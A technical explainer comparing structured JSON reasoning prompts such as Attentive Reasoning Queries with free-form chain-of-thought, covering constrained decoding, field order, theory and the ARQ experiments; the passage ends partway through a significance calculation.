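# Structured JSON reasoning prompts and free-form chain-of-thought: claimed advantages and the evidence

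## What structured JSON reasoning and free-form chain-of-thought are

Structured JSON reasoning and free-form chain-of-thought are two ways of making a large language model work through a problem in writing before it answers. In free-form chain-of-thought, the model writes its reasoning steps in ordinary text and in its own order. In structured JSON reasoning, a developer sets named fields in advance, often worded as questions such as "does this rule apply now?", and the model fills them in order, ending with the answer. JSON is a plain-text notation for data that almost any program can read. Advocates of the structured version say it makes models follow instructions better and make fewer errors, and leaves a record people can check. Other researchers have measured worse performance when they required JSON, chiefly on reasoning tasks such as mathematics.

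### Why the order of writing matters

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. The model takes in the prompt (the text from the developer and user) and what it has written so far, then computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process never revises earlier tokens, so each token can depend only on the text before it.

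Reasoning can therefore help an answer only if it comes first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by putting the reasoning after the answer, and their models did about as well on math word problems as with no reasoning at all. The order of fields in JSON can cause the same problem. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that on one task GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field every time, which turned an intended chain-of-thought into a direct answer.

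### One reply, produced three ways

The best-known version of the structured method is Attentive Reasoning Queries (ARQ), which Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025), in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, developed at the company Emcie for customer-service assistants. They illustrate the difficulty with a pizza shop. One rule has the assistant offer a two-for-one deal when a customer orders; another forbids it to recommend pineapple. Both rules have the same trigger, yet the first lapses once the assistant has made the offer, while the second holds for the whole conversation. The assistant must also promise no service that the shop has not listed, such as self-pickup. A prompt for this shop might run:

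```
You are the assistant for a pizza shop that delivers.
1. When a customer is ordering, offer the two-for-one deal once.
2. Never recommend pineapple.
3. Don't promise any service that this prompt doesn't list.
```

So far: the customer has ordered a ham pizza, and you have offered
the deal. The customer now asks what to add to the ham, and whether
they can pick the pizza up themselves.
```

If the developer adds only "Write the reply", the model answers directly:

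```
Mushrooms go well with ham. I have no information about
self-pickup, but we can deliver to you.
```

For free-form chain-of-thought the developer adds "Think step by step, then write the reply". Now the output might be:

```
The customer wants a topping and asks about pickup. I have already
mentioned the deal, so I should not repeat it. Pineapple is out, but
mushrooms suit ham. The prompt lists delivery only, so I can't
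promise pickup.
Reply: Mushrooms go well with ham. I have no information about
self-pickup, but we can deliver to you.
```

The structured version needs a schema, which is a specification of the fields an output must have, their order and their type. In JSON each field consists of a key (its name) and a value, and braces enclose the whole. A reasoning query is a field whose name or description is a specific question that the model must answer on the way to its output. Here the developer adds "Return a JSON object with these fields, in this order":

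```
{
  "did_i_already_offer_the_deal": <true or false>,
  "should_i_offer_it_now": <true or false>,
  "what_must_i_never_recommend": <repeat the rule>,
  "which_service_does_the_customer_want": <name it>,
  "does_the_prompt_list_that_service": <true or false>,
  "reply": <message to the customer>
}
```

and the model returns:

```json
{
  "did_i_already_offer_the_deal": true,
  "should_i_offer_it_now": false,
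  "what_must_i_never_recommend": "pineapple",
  "which_service_does_the_customer_want": "self-pickup",
  "does_the_prompt_list_that_service": false,
  "reply": "Mushrooms go well with ham. I have no information about self-pickup, but we can deliver to you."
}
```

A program reads the "reply" field and shows the customer only that. All three outputs end in the same correct message, and a capable model may well produce it with any of the three approaches. The approaches differ in who decides what the model considers. In the free-form version, the model happened to consider the deal, and on another run it might not. The schema prompts the model to consider it every time, although the model can still get it wrong, and the schema covers only the failures its designer foresaw. If the customer had mentioned a nut allergy, free-form reasoning could have addressed it, but none of the five queries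 would have prompted the model to do so.

The queries used in practice are much longer. Parlant, Emcie's framework for building such assistants, splits the work over several model calls. In the first, the model copies out each rule's condition, explains whether it holds, and records whether the assistant has already carried out the action ("no", "partially" or "fully") and whether it should do so again. It then scores each rule's relevance from 1 to 10, and rules that score 6 or more go forward. Another call decides which software tools to run. In the last call, the model drafts a message, lists every fact and service in the draft with its source, and marks whether that source is in the prompt. If a check fails, the model drafts again, up to five times.

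### Three ingredients under one name

"Structured" covers three things that a developer can adopt separately: the questions, the JSON syntax, and the enforcement of that syntax while the model writes. The shop could put its five questions in a numbered list and let the model answer in sentences, without JSON. Or it could use JSON with a single open field called "reasoning" before the reply, which would provide the syntax but no questions about deals or pineapple. *SEAR* (2026), a system for evaluating traffic to language models, comes close to this second design. It puts one temporary reasoning field first in the schema, though the field's description contains some guidance on what to check.

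| Arrangement | Task-specific questions | JSON syntax | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form chain-of-thought | no | no | no |
| The five questions, answered in prose | yes | no | no |
| JSON with one open reasoning field, on request | no | yes | no |
| JSON with reasoning queries, on request | yes | yes | no |
| JSON with reasoning queries, enforced | yes | yes | yes |

Free-form chain-of-thought and JSON reasoning prompts differ in at least two ways, so a difference in results does not show which one caused it. Some newer experiments vary these factors separately. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) compared a JSON schema with a plain-prose prompt that requests the same analysis (an understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, and checked steps). *The Format Tax* (2026) separately varies whether the prompt shows the format and whether the software enforces it. It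 omits the case where the software enforces a format that the prompt doesn't mention, because that combination produced incoherent text.

### How developers obtain JSON

The simplest method is a format instruction, which requests JSON in the prompt but does not enforce it. The shop prompt above works this way, and Karov and colleagues also describe instructing the model to return a JSON object. Even with careful prompting, the output can have errors such as invalid syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types, according to *Structured outputs*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation.

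JSON mode is an API setting that makes a model produce valid JSON, except in edge cases such as an output that breaks off early. It doesn't enforce a particular schema, so the model could still leave out the question about the deal or put the reply first. The developer must also mention JSON in the prompt. Otherwise, according to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide, the model may produce whitespace until it hits the token limit.

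Constrained decoding goes further by blocking every token that would break the required format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes software that first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are legal. After each token, the software works out which tokens could legally come next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Once the shop's model has written the key "should_i_offer_it_now" and a colon, only "true" or "false" can follow, apart from whitespace. The fields also appear in the order of the schema, so a designer can make the model write the queries before the reply by placing them first.

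In OpenAI's own tests on complex schemas, an older GPT-4 model matched the schema less than 40% of the time. Training brought a newer model to 93%, and constrained decoding brought it to 100%. These figures measure only whether the output fits the schema. The model still chooses the values, such as "true" or "false", and OpenAI notes that it can choose wrongly. The output can also fail to match the schema if the model refuses the request or runs out of tokens. Researchers do not always use the terms the same way. Tam and colleagues, for example, class JSON mode as constrained decoding because they assume providers implement it that way.

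Forced function calling is an indirect way to get JSON. A function here is an operation in the developer's software, such as a stock lookup, which the model triggers by writing the function's name and its arguments as JSON. The developer can require such a call and keep the arguments. The programmer Simon Willison described doing this with a function he never intended to run, to get data in the shape he wanted. Fan found that, in practice, models forced to make a call wrote nothing before the arguments, so any reasoning had to fit inside the function's parameters.

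A developer can also avoid the choice with two-pass generation, in which the model first answers in free text and then converts the answer to JSON.

Developers train reasoning models to reason in a separate phase, often hidden from the user, before producing visible output. If a schema governs only the visible output, the model still reasons in free form first, so results from older models may not apply to reasoning models.

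### From worked examples to reasoning queries

Chain-of-thought prompting dates from January 2022. Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions in the prompt, eight for most of their arithmetic tests, and large models imitated the pattern. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could have much the same effect without any examples.

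JSON-like reasoning plans followed in 2023. In *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) asked models to work out which character in a story needed help. Their prompt, Foresee and Reflect, ended in a fixed template whose keys the model copied and filled in. One key, "Can I help with it now by providing information?", is effectively a reasoning query. In *Self-Discover*, Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024) had the model compose its own plan for each type of task and then fill in the values. Gunasekara and Ratnayake (2025), in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover*, print both kinds of template. The composed one has keys that read as instructions, such as "Identify the consequences of each event". ARQ, introduced in 2025, uses queries that designers write by hand to address the known failures of one application.

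*Self-Discover* is an early example of confusing the effect of a prompt's questions with the effect of its syntax. It justifies its JSON-like layout partly by findings that following JSON improves reasoning, and cites the Foresee and Reflect paper for this. But that paper never tested the layout on its own. In its experiments, removing either the questions about the future or the questions about helping lowered accuracy. The paper also says that any method that captured those two steps should suit the task, which attributes the benefit to the questions rather than to JSON.

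### What advocates claim, and what would test it

The central claim is that structured JSON reasoning improves instruction adherence, or how often an output satisfies the rules in the prompt. Karov and colleagues base this on their own tests, in which ARQ passed 90.2% of runs against 86.1% for chain-of-thought. Their company's documentation, Parlant's *Enforcement & Explainability*, uses the term "enforcement" for a prompting method meant to make the model more likely to comply. Newsletters such as Daily Dose of DS's *ARQ* repeat the claim to practitioners, presenting the method as a remedy for assistants that start offering refunds despite instructions not to. To test the claim, researchers would run the same conversations many times under each method, since outputs vary, and score each rule separately, since repeating a discount and recommending pineapple are different failures. They would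 also need a version that asks the same questions in prose, to separate the effect of the JSON format from that of the questions.

The claim of fewer errors is broader, because it includes tasks where the problem itself is hard, not just tasks where the rules are hard to remember. It is measured by accuracy on questions with known answers. The format penalty is accuracy with free text minus accuracy with a required format on the same questions, in percentage points. A model that scores 80% in free text and 74% in JSON has a format penalty of 6 points, and a negative penalty means that the format helped. Researchers have to score whether the answer is right separately from whether a program could read it.

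Another claimed advantage is traceability, or how easily a person or program can find the step at which an output went wrong. Karov and colleagues argue that a designer can see exactly which query failed. This is plausible for the shop, where the fault seems to lie in the first field if it reads "false" and the assistant repeats the deal. But Wei and colleagues claimed the same advantage for free text from the start, calling the chain of thought an "interpretable window" that gives opportunities for debugging, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists auditable reasoning among its benefits. Testing whether JSON is easier to trace would require giving reviewers failed outputs of both kinds and recording how often and how fast they find the faulty step.

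Finding a faulty step is of little use if the step had no bearing on the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written rationale can mislead about this. If the first field correctly reads "true" and the second "false", but the assistant offers the deal again anyway, the record is tidy but doesn't explain the reply. A direct test of faithfulness is to change a field, let the model continue from there, and see whether the reply changes.

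Karov and colleagues make the last claim cautiously, saying that well-designed queries can sometimes use fewer tokens than free-form reasoning. In their measurements, this held for one of three components, the one that decides which rules apply, where many answers are short. A fair token count would include the schema in the prompt, any hidden reasoning, and retries after malformed output, because the developer pays for those too.

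## Theoretical reasons why a schema might help or harm

A schema can affect a model's answer by changing the text that comes before the answer and, if software enforces the schema, by limiting which tokens the model can write. The benefits that advocates propose would come from the change in text, while the proposed harms would come from both the change in text and the limits on tokens.

### Restating a rule just before the reply

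Karov and colleagues note that language models recall information better when it appears near the end of the context, meaning the prompt plus the output so far. In a long conversation at the pizza shop, the pineapple rule may be thousands of tokens back. A field that makes the model repeat the rule puts a copy just before the reply.

The idea goes back to the 2024 "lost in the middle" finding by Liu and colleagues that models did best with information at the beginning or end of the context and markedly worse with information in between. So a rule at the very top of the prompt is not in the worst position, and a copy should help most when the original is in the middle of a long context. Newer results are less consistent. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reviews a study of 20 models that favoured earlier instructions, and another in which some models favoured early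 text and others late text. A late copy should help less with models that favour early text.

In the most closely related experiments, the developer rather than the model repeats the prompt. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, sent seven models the whole prompt twice. Across 70 combinations of model and test, accuracy rose significantly in 47 and fell significantly in none. On one task, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, a small Gemini model's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not improve accuracy, so extra length does not explain the effect.

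The effect nearly vanished when the researchers told the models to think step by step, with 5 gains, 1 loss and 22 results showing no clear difference. They had expected this because written reasoning often begins by repeating the request. If that is right, free-form chain-of-thought already provides part of the benefit that ARQ aims for, but only part, since a model that restates the customer's question may still leave out the rule about pineapple.

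Repeating only part of the prompt has given weaker results. Shaier (2024), in *Asking Again and Again*, repeated only the question and found no effect on three question-answering datasets. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) repeated the output instruction at the end of a prompt for detecting depression in social media posts. Mistral's models improved by more than 10%, most others improved by 1–2%, and two got worse.

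None of these experiments had the model write the copy itself, as a reasoning query does. A researcher could isolate the effect of copying by deleting the fields that only repeat text and keeping those that require a judgement. Karov and colleagues compared complete schemas with complete alternatives, so their results can't separate the effect of copying from that of the judgement fields.

### The attention hypothesis and the scaling curve

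Karov and colleagues' second, more speculative explanation is that repeating an instruction strengthens the attention patterns between that instruction and the customer's message. Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In their example, the model copies out a rule's condition ("answering questions") and action ("be concise") before it judges whether the rule is relevant.

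Copying the rule could plausibly help for a reason other than the copy being recent. The shop's rules come before the conversation, so the model processed them without access to the customer's message. The copy comes after both and can combine information from both. Leviathan and colleagues give much the same reason for repeating prompts. Their finding that repetition helped more on multiple-choice tests when the answer options came before the question fits this explanation, but is indirect support at best. A direct test would block attention from the reply to the copied rule and check whether the model then breaks the rule more often. Karov and colleagues put the investigation outside the scope of their paper.

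The ARQ paper also includes a curve based on practical experience, which it says was not tested. In the curve, accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning under both ARQ and free-form chain-of-thought, but rises further with ARQ. The paper's explanation is that regular queries prevent the loss of focus that can set in during long free-form reasoning. The published token counts give only one average per component and method, which is too little to trace a curve. Testing it would require running each method at several reasoning lengths on the same tasks.

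### Steps that the model cannot leave out

A model that reasons freely may never check whether it has already offered the deal. Once the key "did_i_already_offer_the_deal" is in the output, the most likely continuation is an answer to it. Constrained decoding makes a required key appear on every run, whereas a model that is only told to use the format could still omit it. If this reasoning is right, a schema should reduce forgotten checks, but it won't necessarily make the model better at each check.

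A key can also work as an instruction. ARQ's schema for judging rules has a key that tells the model to capitalise exact words from the rule in its explanations, with the value "true". *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) tested the wording of keys on its own. The software enforced one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and Le renamed the reasoning field from "steps" to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step and show all its reasoning.

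On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the longer key raised accuracy for five of seven models, by up to 7.8 points, and lowered it for the other two, by 3.2 and 12.0 points. In these tests, the prompt still described the field as "steps", so the models had to write a key the prompt didn't mention. When the prompt used the long key too, the model that had lost 12 points finished 8 points above its starting score. The mismatch may have caused the loss, though Le leaves the reason open. On a harder math test, most effects were too small to tell from noise, but one model lost 17.8 points. The wording of a key can therefore affect accuracy, but a designer can't assume it will help. Le's key was a general exhortation, so task-specific queries like the shop's remain untested.

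### An answer placed before its reasons

The best-tested of the proposed harms comes from placing the answer field before the reasoning field. In *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse*, Castillo (2024) gave GPT-4o a set of reasoning puzzles with two schemas that differed only in field order. The model scored 46.7% with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. A developer may not notice the problem. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, Castillo later tested Google's Gemini and found that the software sorted keys alphabetically, which put "answer" before "reasoning" and lowered the scores.

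Jo reports a case in ordinary prose, in which the question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. With a short prompt that made it state the situation and the task before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right answer, "drive", in all 100 trials of a follow-up check. Jo then put the same steps into a product's 60-line prompt, which also contained instructions such as "Lead with specifics". The success rate fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. One output began with "Walk" and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash. However, the two prompts differ in far more than order, and the case covers only one question.

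*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) offers a cleaner causal test, using diffusion language models. Unlike most language models, these don't have to write from left to right, so they can generate the answer before finishing the reasoning that precedes it in the output. The researchers delayed filling a marked answer slot in three such models. All three were more accurate than when the researchers delayed a position in the reasoning by the same amount.

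But reasoning written before the answer can also mislead a model. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) had models choose between statements about an image. Putting the answer first changed 39 of the larger model's 500 predictions, correcting 29 and making eight wrong. The paper's proposed explanation is that reasoning about a wrong option can make the model more likely to choose it. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) asked models to label documents and quote evidence. GPT-4 mostly did slightly better with the label first, while Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference. *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* tested both orders on classifying paintings by style, and the order changed the scores of four GPT models by less than two points.

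These results suggest that putting the reasoning before the answer helps when the answer depends on intermediate steps, but makes little difference or hurts when the model can answer without them. Order can also change a judgement without making it clearly better or worse. *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 graded dialogues in JSON, the average score was 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first.

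ARQ puts its queries before the reply, which avoids the problem for the output as a whole, but the problem can recur within a query. In the shop's schema, "did_i_already_offer_the_deal" takes only "true" or "false", so the model has no room to review the conversation before answering. ARQ's own schema avoids this for most of its verdicts by putting an explanation field before them.

### Shorter reasoning and more to keep track of

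Short fields encourage short values, and a schema that reduces an argument to a few phrases might lower accuracy simply by shortening it. Jo cites a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which longer reasoning steps improved accuracy even when they added no new information. If shortening is the cause, correct answers should turn wrong more often the more a format shortens the output. *The Format Tax* tested for this and found a U-shaped relation, with more such reversals at both extremes, so shortening can't be the only cause. Some schemas also don't shorten the output. ARQ's message-writing step used 596 tokens on average, compared with 330 for chain-of-thought.

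Another suggestion is that brackets, quotation marks and field order compete with the problem for the model's capacity. Writing a bracket takes no computation away from the next word, because the model runs once for each token, but each run has to keep track of the argument as well as which braces are open and which fields remain. If this is a real burden, it should affect small models and deeply nested schemas most, and it should arise even when nothing enforces the format. *The Format Tax* measures the total loss from requesting a format, but not how much of it, if any, comes from this burden.

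### Blocking tokens one at a time

Constrained decoding adds a mechanism of its own. Let p(t) be the model's probability for token t at some point in the output. The software multiplies p(t) by v(t), which is 1 if the token can still lead to a valid output and 0 if it can't. It then divides by the total that remains, so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

$$q(t) = \frac{p(t)\,v(t)}{\sum_u p(u)\,v(u)}$$

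Suppose the shop's model has just written "should_i_offer_it_now" and a colon, with these invented probabilities:

| Next token | p | v | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| true | 0.10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| false | 0.05 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Since | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The model gave 85% to some way of writing "no", yet the output will be "true" two times in three, because the software blocks answers based on their spelling, regardless of meaning. This is an extreme case, because a prompt that asks for "true" or "false" would move most of the 0.80 on other ways of writing "no" to "false" before the software blocked anything.

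*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general measure. The "feasible mass" is the valid tokens' share of the probability, here 0.15. Each step adds the logarithm of 1 divided by the feasible mass, here about 1.9, and the sum over the whole output is the "projection tax". Forced punctuation can raise it. If the model would naturally begin "The answer is", an opening brace is improbable, and each forced token takes the model further into text it would rarely produce, which may shift the probabilities when it reaches the answer.

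The example is the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, with a schema that has a single answer field. The model answered 27 under constrained decoding, but gave the correct answer, 14, when it first wrote a free draft. 27 is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step, so the lack of room for working explains the mistake at least as well as the forced braces do. The tax also measures only how far the probabilities moved, not whether they moved towards a wrong answer.

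A separate distortion arises because the software checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to reach one. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, adapted from earlier work. The valid outputs are 00000 and every five-digit string of 0s and 1s that starts with 1, 17 strings in all. The model assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 at every step. Sampling among all valid outputs in proportion to the model's own probabilities would give each string a 1/17 chance. Token-by-token sampling instead gives each first digit a 1/2 chance, since both are legal. Only 0s can follow a first 0, so 00000 comes up half the time.

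Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) derived the exact correction in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. The software should multiply p(t) by the probability that the model would complete a valid output if left unconstrained after t, instead of by v(t). In the example, that probability is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which gives the right split of 1/17 to 16/17. The bias can be large with a real model. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral complied about 90% of the time, but only 30% of the time with token-by-token blocking under this grammar.

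No one can compute the correction exactly in practice, because it involves every possible continuation. Park and colleagues estimate it by sampling repeatedly, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the estimate can take thousands of samples to start converging. Özgü and colleagues train a small add-on model to predict it, with a running time no more than 1.25 times that of plain blocking. Both groups tested mainly on formal languages such as program code and judged success largely by closeness to the model's own probabilities, which does not show that JSON reasoning gets more answers right.

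The risk of a reasoning schema depends on its fields. An open text field carries little risk, since almost any text can continue to a valid end. A list of permitted values can force the model into a wrong one. If the shop's schema accepted only "delivery" and "self-service", a model that began "self-" on the way to "self-pickup" would have to finish with "self-service". In *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) found that the software itself can also lower accuracy. A model's tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar, so a crude implementation can block the tokens the model would usually use to write valid output.

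The best theoretical defence of constrained decoding comes from Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*. They fix the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format, and assume that the correct answer is valid in that format. Blocking invalid tokens then divides the probability of that answer by a number no greater than 1 at each step, so the probability never falls. In the table above, the probability of "false" rises from 0.05 to 0.33.

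This doesn't contradict the earlier example, because the proof counts an answer as correct only if it is in the required format. A person reading the unconstrained output would also have accepted "No", and by that standard the chance of a correct answer fell from 0.85 to 0.33. The proof also assumes that the reasoning stays the same, whereas an enforced ARQ schema shapes it. For that case, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that enforcement could help or harm, and that it helps when the enforced steps lead the model along a good reasoning path. Measurements also disagree about how much of the loss comes from the decoder. *The Format Tax* attributes most of the loss to the prompt, while *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcement lowered scores by between 1.2 and 25.3 points on three models.

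### What a model can compute without room to reason

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) proved in *CRANE* that a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if its grammar allows only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no". This limit holds no matter how well the software samples. TC⁰ problems are those that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input. The circuit can grow wider with the input, and each of its gates can check whether enough of its inputs are on. Such circuits suit work that can happen all at once, such as counting. Most theorists believe that they can't solve every problem in which each step depends on the last and the number of steps grows with the input.

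Banerjee and colleagues use the example of deciding whether a route connects two points on a map of one-way streets. A model that must answer immediately has only one pass to compute the answer, so it cannot be right for maps of every size unless two complexity classes that theorists believe are different turn out to be the same. A model that writes intermediate steps avoids this limit because each token adds another pass. Conversely, they proved that for any step-by-step procedure of reasonable length, some model can carry it out under a grammar that has a reasoning part followed by the answer.

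The limit does not cover a schema with an open text field. Such a field allows infinitely many outputs, and the paper lists infinite grammars as an open question. A reasoning field followed by an answer field has the same shape as the grammar in the converse result, so the theory gives no reason to expect a loss of computing power there. (Any real system caps the number of tokens, which makes its outputs finite, but the same is true of free text.)

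However, an open field can help only with the fields that come after it, and the shop's open "reply" field comes last. If every earlier field took only "true", "false" or a value from a short list, the model would reach those verdicts in a fixed number of passes, and the proof's reasoning would apply to them. This hardly matters for the shop, since checking whether an offer has already been made doesn't require a long chain of steps. It could matter for a schema with a field for whether an order satisfies dozens of rules that depend on each other. A plain prompt that allows only "yes" or "no" has the same limit, and a reasoning model avoids it in both cases if it works through the problem before the required format takes effect.

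## Direct tests of Attentive Reasoning Queries against chain-of-thought

The direct evidence for ARQ comes mainly from one experiment, which Karov and colleagues ran inside Parlant, their company's framework for customer-service assistants. They built three versions of the same system: one answered without reasoning, one used free-form chain-of-thought, and one filled in ARQ's fields. Across 87 test scenarios, ARQ scored about four percentage points higher than chain-of-thought. But the versions differed in more than the structure of their reasoning, so the queries may not explain the whole gap.

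### How Parlant divides the work

Each rule in Parlant, called a guideline, has a condition and an action, such as "when discussing weather, use metric units". The designer also supplies a profile of the assistant, a glossary, and a set of tools, such as one that looks up an order.

Three modules handle each customer message: the guideline proposer picks the guidelines that apply, the tool caller picks the tools, and the message generator writes the reply.

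Parlant's documentation page *Engine Overview* explains this split. Models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows, so the call that writes the reply should contain only the few that matter now. The guideline proposer and tool caller can run several times before each reply, because a tool's result may make another guideline relevant. In the page's example, a customer asks a bank's assistant for a balance, the tool returns $15,000, and this triggers a guideline to recommend investments to anyone with more than $10,000.

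All three versions in the experiment had this machinery, so the chain-of-thought version was much better equipped than an ordinary prompt ending in "think step by step". It also means the results can't show how ARQ would perform in a simple assistant with all its rules in one prompt, like the pizza shop's.

### The guideline proposer's fields on one rule

Suppose the shop ran on Parlant, and the customer who has already heard about the two-for-one deal now asks what to add to the ham. The guideline proposer's output for that rule might look like the example below, which uses Parlant's keys with invented values. It omits one key, which tells the model to capitalise words it copies from the action.

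```json
{
  "guideline_id": "1",
  "condition": "the customer is ordering a pizza",
  "condition_application_rationale": "They are still choosing toppings",
  "condition_applies": true,
  "action": "offer the two-for-one deal",
  "guideline_is_continuous": false,
  "guideline_previously_applied_rationale": {
    "offer the two-for-one deal": "My first message did OFFER THE TWO-FOR-ONE DEAL"
  },
  "guideline_current_application_refers_to_a_new_or_subtly_different_context_or_information": "No, it is still the same order",
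  "guideline_previously_applied": "fully",
  "guideline_should_reapply": false,
  "applies_score": 2
}
```

The model first explains whether the condition holds, then writes "true". Next it records whether the action is continuous, meaning it must hold for the whole conversation, as the pineapple ban does. It then breaks the action into parts and explains for each part whether the assistant has already done it. It also addresses whether anything has changed that would justify repeating the action. The verdicts "fully" and "false" come after these explanations. If the model had written "partially", it would also have had to fill in a field on whether the missing part was cosmetic or functional.

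The "guideline_is_continuous" field is oddly placed. Under the schema, the model should fill it in only if the assistant has already applied the guideline, but the model doesn't record whether the assistant has done so until several fields later. The model also has to decide whether the action is continuous without first writing an explanation.

Parlant's software then reads the result. A guideline that the assistant has already applied needs "true" in "guideline_should_reapply" as well as the usual score of at least 6. Even if the model had carelessly scored the deal at 9, the software would have dropped it. The benefit of this second condition comes from output that a program can read, rather than from better reasoning. Karov and colleagues describe the condition only for ARQ.

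The prompt also includes advice on when to repeat an action. Prohibitions generally continue to apply. A guideline that only requires the assistant to mention something is usually complete once it has done so, and a one-time action should be repeated only if its condition stopped being true and then became true again. According to Karov and colleagues, all three versions had the same base prompt and instructions. So the chain-of-thought version apparently had this advice too, and ARQ's contribution was to make the model apply it to each guideline in turn.

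A log in Parlant's documentation shows why the schema splits actions into parts. The guideline is to get the order number and item name from a customer who wants to return something, and then help with the return. The model's output lists the two steps separately, marks both as not yet done, and gives the guideline a score of 9. If the assistant had already asked for the order number, a single yes-or-no field could have hidden the fact that the other step still had to be done.

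The tool caller's schema is similar but longer. The model repeats the customer's last message, states what the customer needs and whether the assistant has already dealt with it, and notes any subtleties of the tool. It then scores the tool, evaluates its arguments, checks whether an identical call is already under way, and compares the tool with others it has rejected. In the message generator's schema, the model first states what the customer needs and what the assistant lacks the information to help with. It then writes up to three "insights" of its own, such as that the customer is vegetarian, before drafting and checking a reply.

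### The test and its results

Each scenario consisted of a configured assistant, a conversation ending in a customer's message, and criteria for success. Twenty-two scenarios tested only the guideline proposer, and a run passed only if the module picked exactly the right set of guidelines. The other 65 tested all three modules together. For most of these, a language model judged whether the reply met written criteria, such as including the offer of a 10% discount. When a scenario needed a tool, the assistant also had to pick the right one and supply the right arguments. Every version ran every scenario five times on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model without a separate reasoning phase.

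| Version | Guideline proposer alone | All three modules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 70.43% | 85.31% | 81.54% |
| Chain-of-thought | 80.87% | 87.81% | 86.05% |
| ARQ | 84.24% | 92.19% | 90.17% |

When the task was only to pick guidelines, chain-of-thought brought most of the improvement, scoring 10.4 points above no reasoning, and ARQ added another 3.4. With all three modules, chain-of-thought gained only 2.5 points and ARQ added 4.4. Most of ARQ's advantage therefore comes from the scenarios that include tool calls and a written reply. Karov and colleagues did not mix methods across modules, such as using ARQ for the reply and chain-of-thought for the rest, so we can't tell which module's queries were responsible.

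According to Karov and colleagues, the scenarios that ARQ passed and chain-of-thought failed were mostly of two kinds. In some, the assistant had to decide whether to act on a guideline again after already following it. Others tested whether the assistant would offer facts or services that nothing in its prompt or tools supported. ARQ's fields address these failures most directly, so this pattern would be expected if the queries work as intended, but also if their designers wrote them with similar scenarios in mind. Karov and colleagues don't report how many scenarios only ARQ passed, or how many only chain-of-thought passed.

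ARQ's cost depended on the module. These are the average numbers of output tokens:

| Module | No reasoning | Chain-of-thought | ARQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline proposer | 48 | 405 | 289 |
| Tool caller | 68 | 180 | 550 |
| Message generator | 54 | 330 | 596 |

In the guideline proposer, ARQ used 29% fewer tokens than chain-of-thought and scored higher. Karov and colleagues attribute this to the task, since deciding whether a guideline is active allows short answers and has fewer edge cases. In the other two modules, ARQ used about three times and 1.8 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought. One call to each module produces a total of 1,435 output tokens with ARQ, 915 with chain-of-thought and 170 with no reasoning. These figures exclude the prompt, which is also longer with ARQ because it must include the schema.

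### How firm a four-point gap is

Karov and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests, but their percentages imply rough failure counts. Each version had 435 runs, five for each of 87 scenarios. Chain-of-thought failed about 61 runs and ARQ about 43, so the 4.1-point gap is about 18 runs, or roughly 30% fewer failures with ARQ.

(The published percentages don't quite match the stated numbers of scenarios. Five runs of 22 scenarios can't produce 70.43%, for instance, whereas five runs of 23 can. Most of the figures fit a split of 23 and 64 instead of 22 and 65, and ARQ's 84.24% fits neither. Recalculating the totals with the other split barely moves the gap.)

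A 95% interval shows how large or small the true gap could plausibly be, given the luck of the draw in a test of this size. Treating all 435 runs of each version as independent, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.902 \times 0.098}{435} + \frac{0.861 \times 0.139}{435}} \approx 0.022$$

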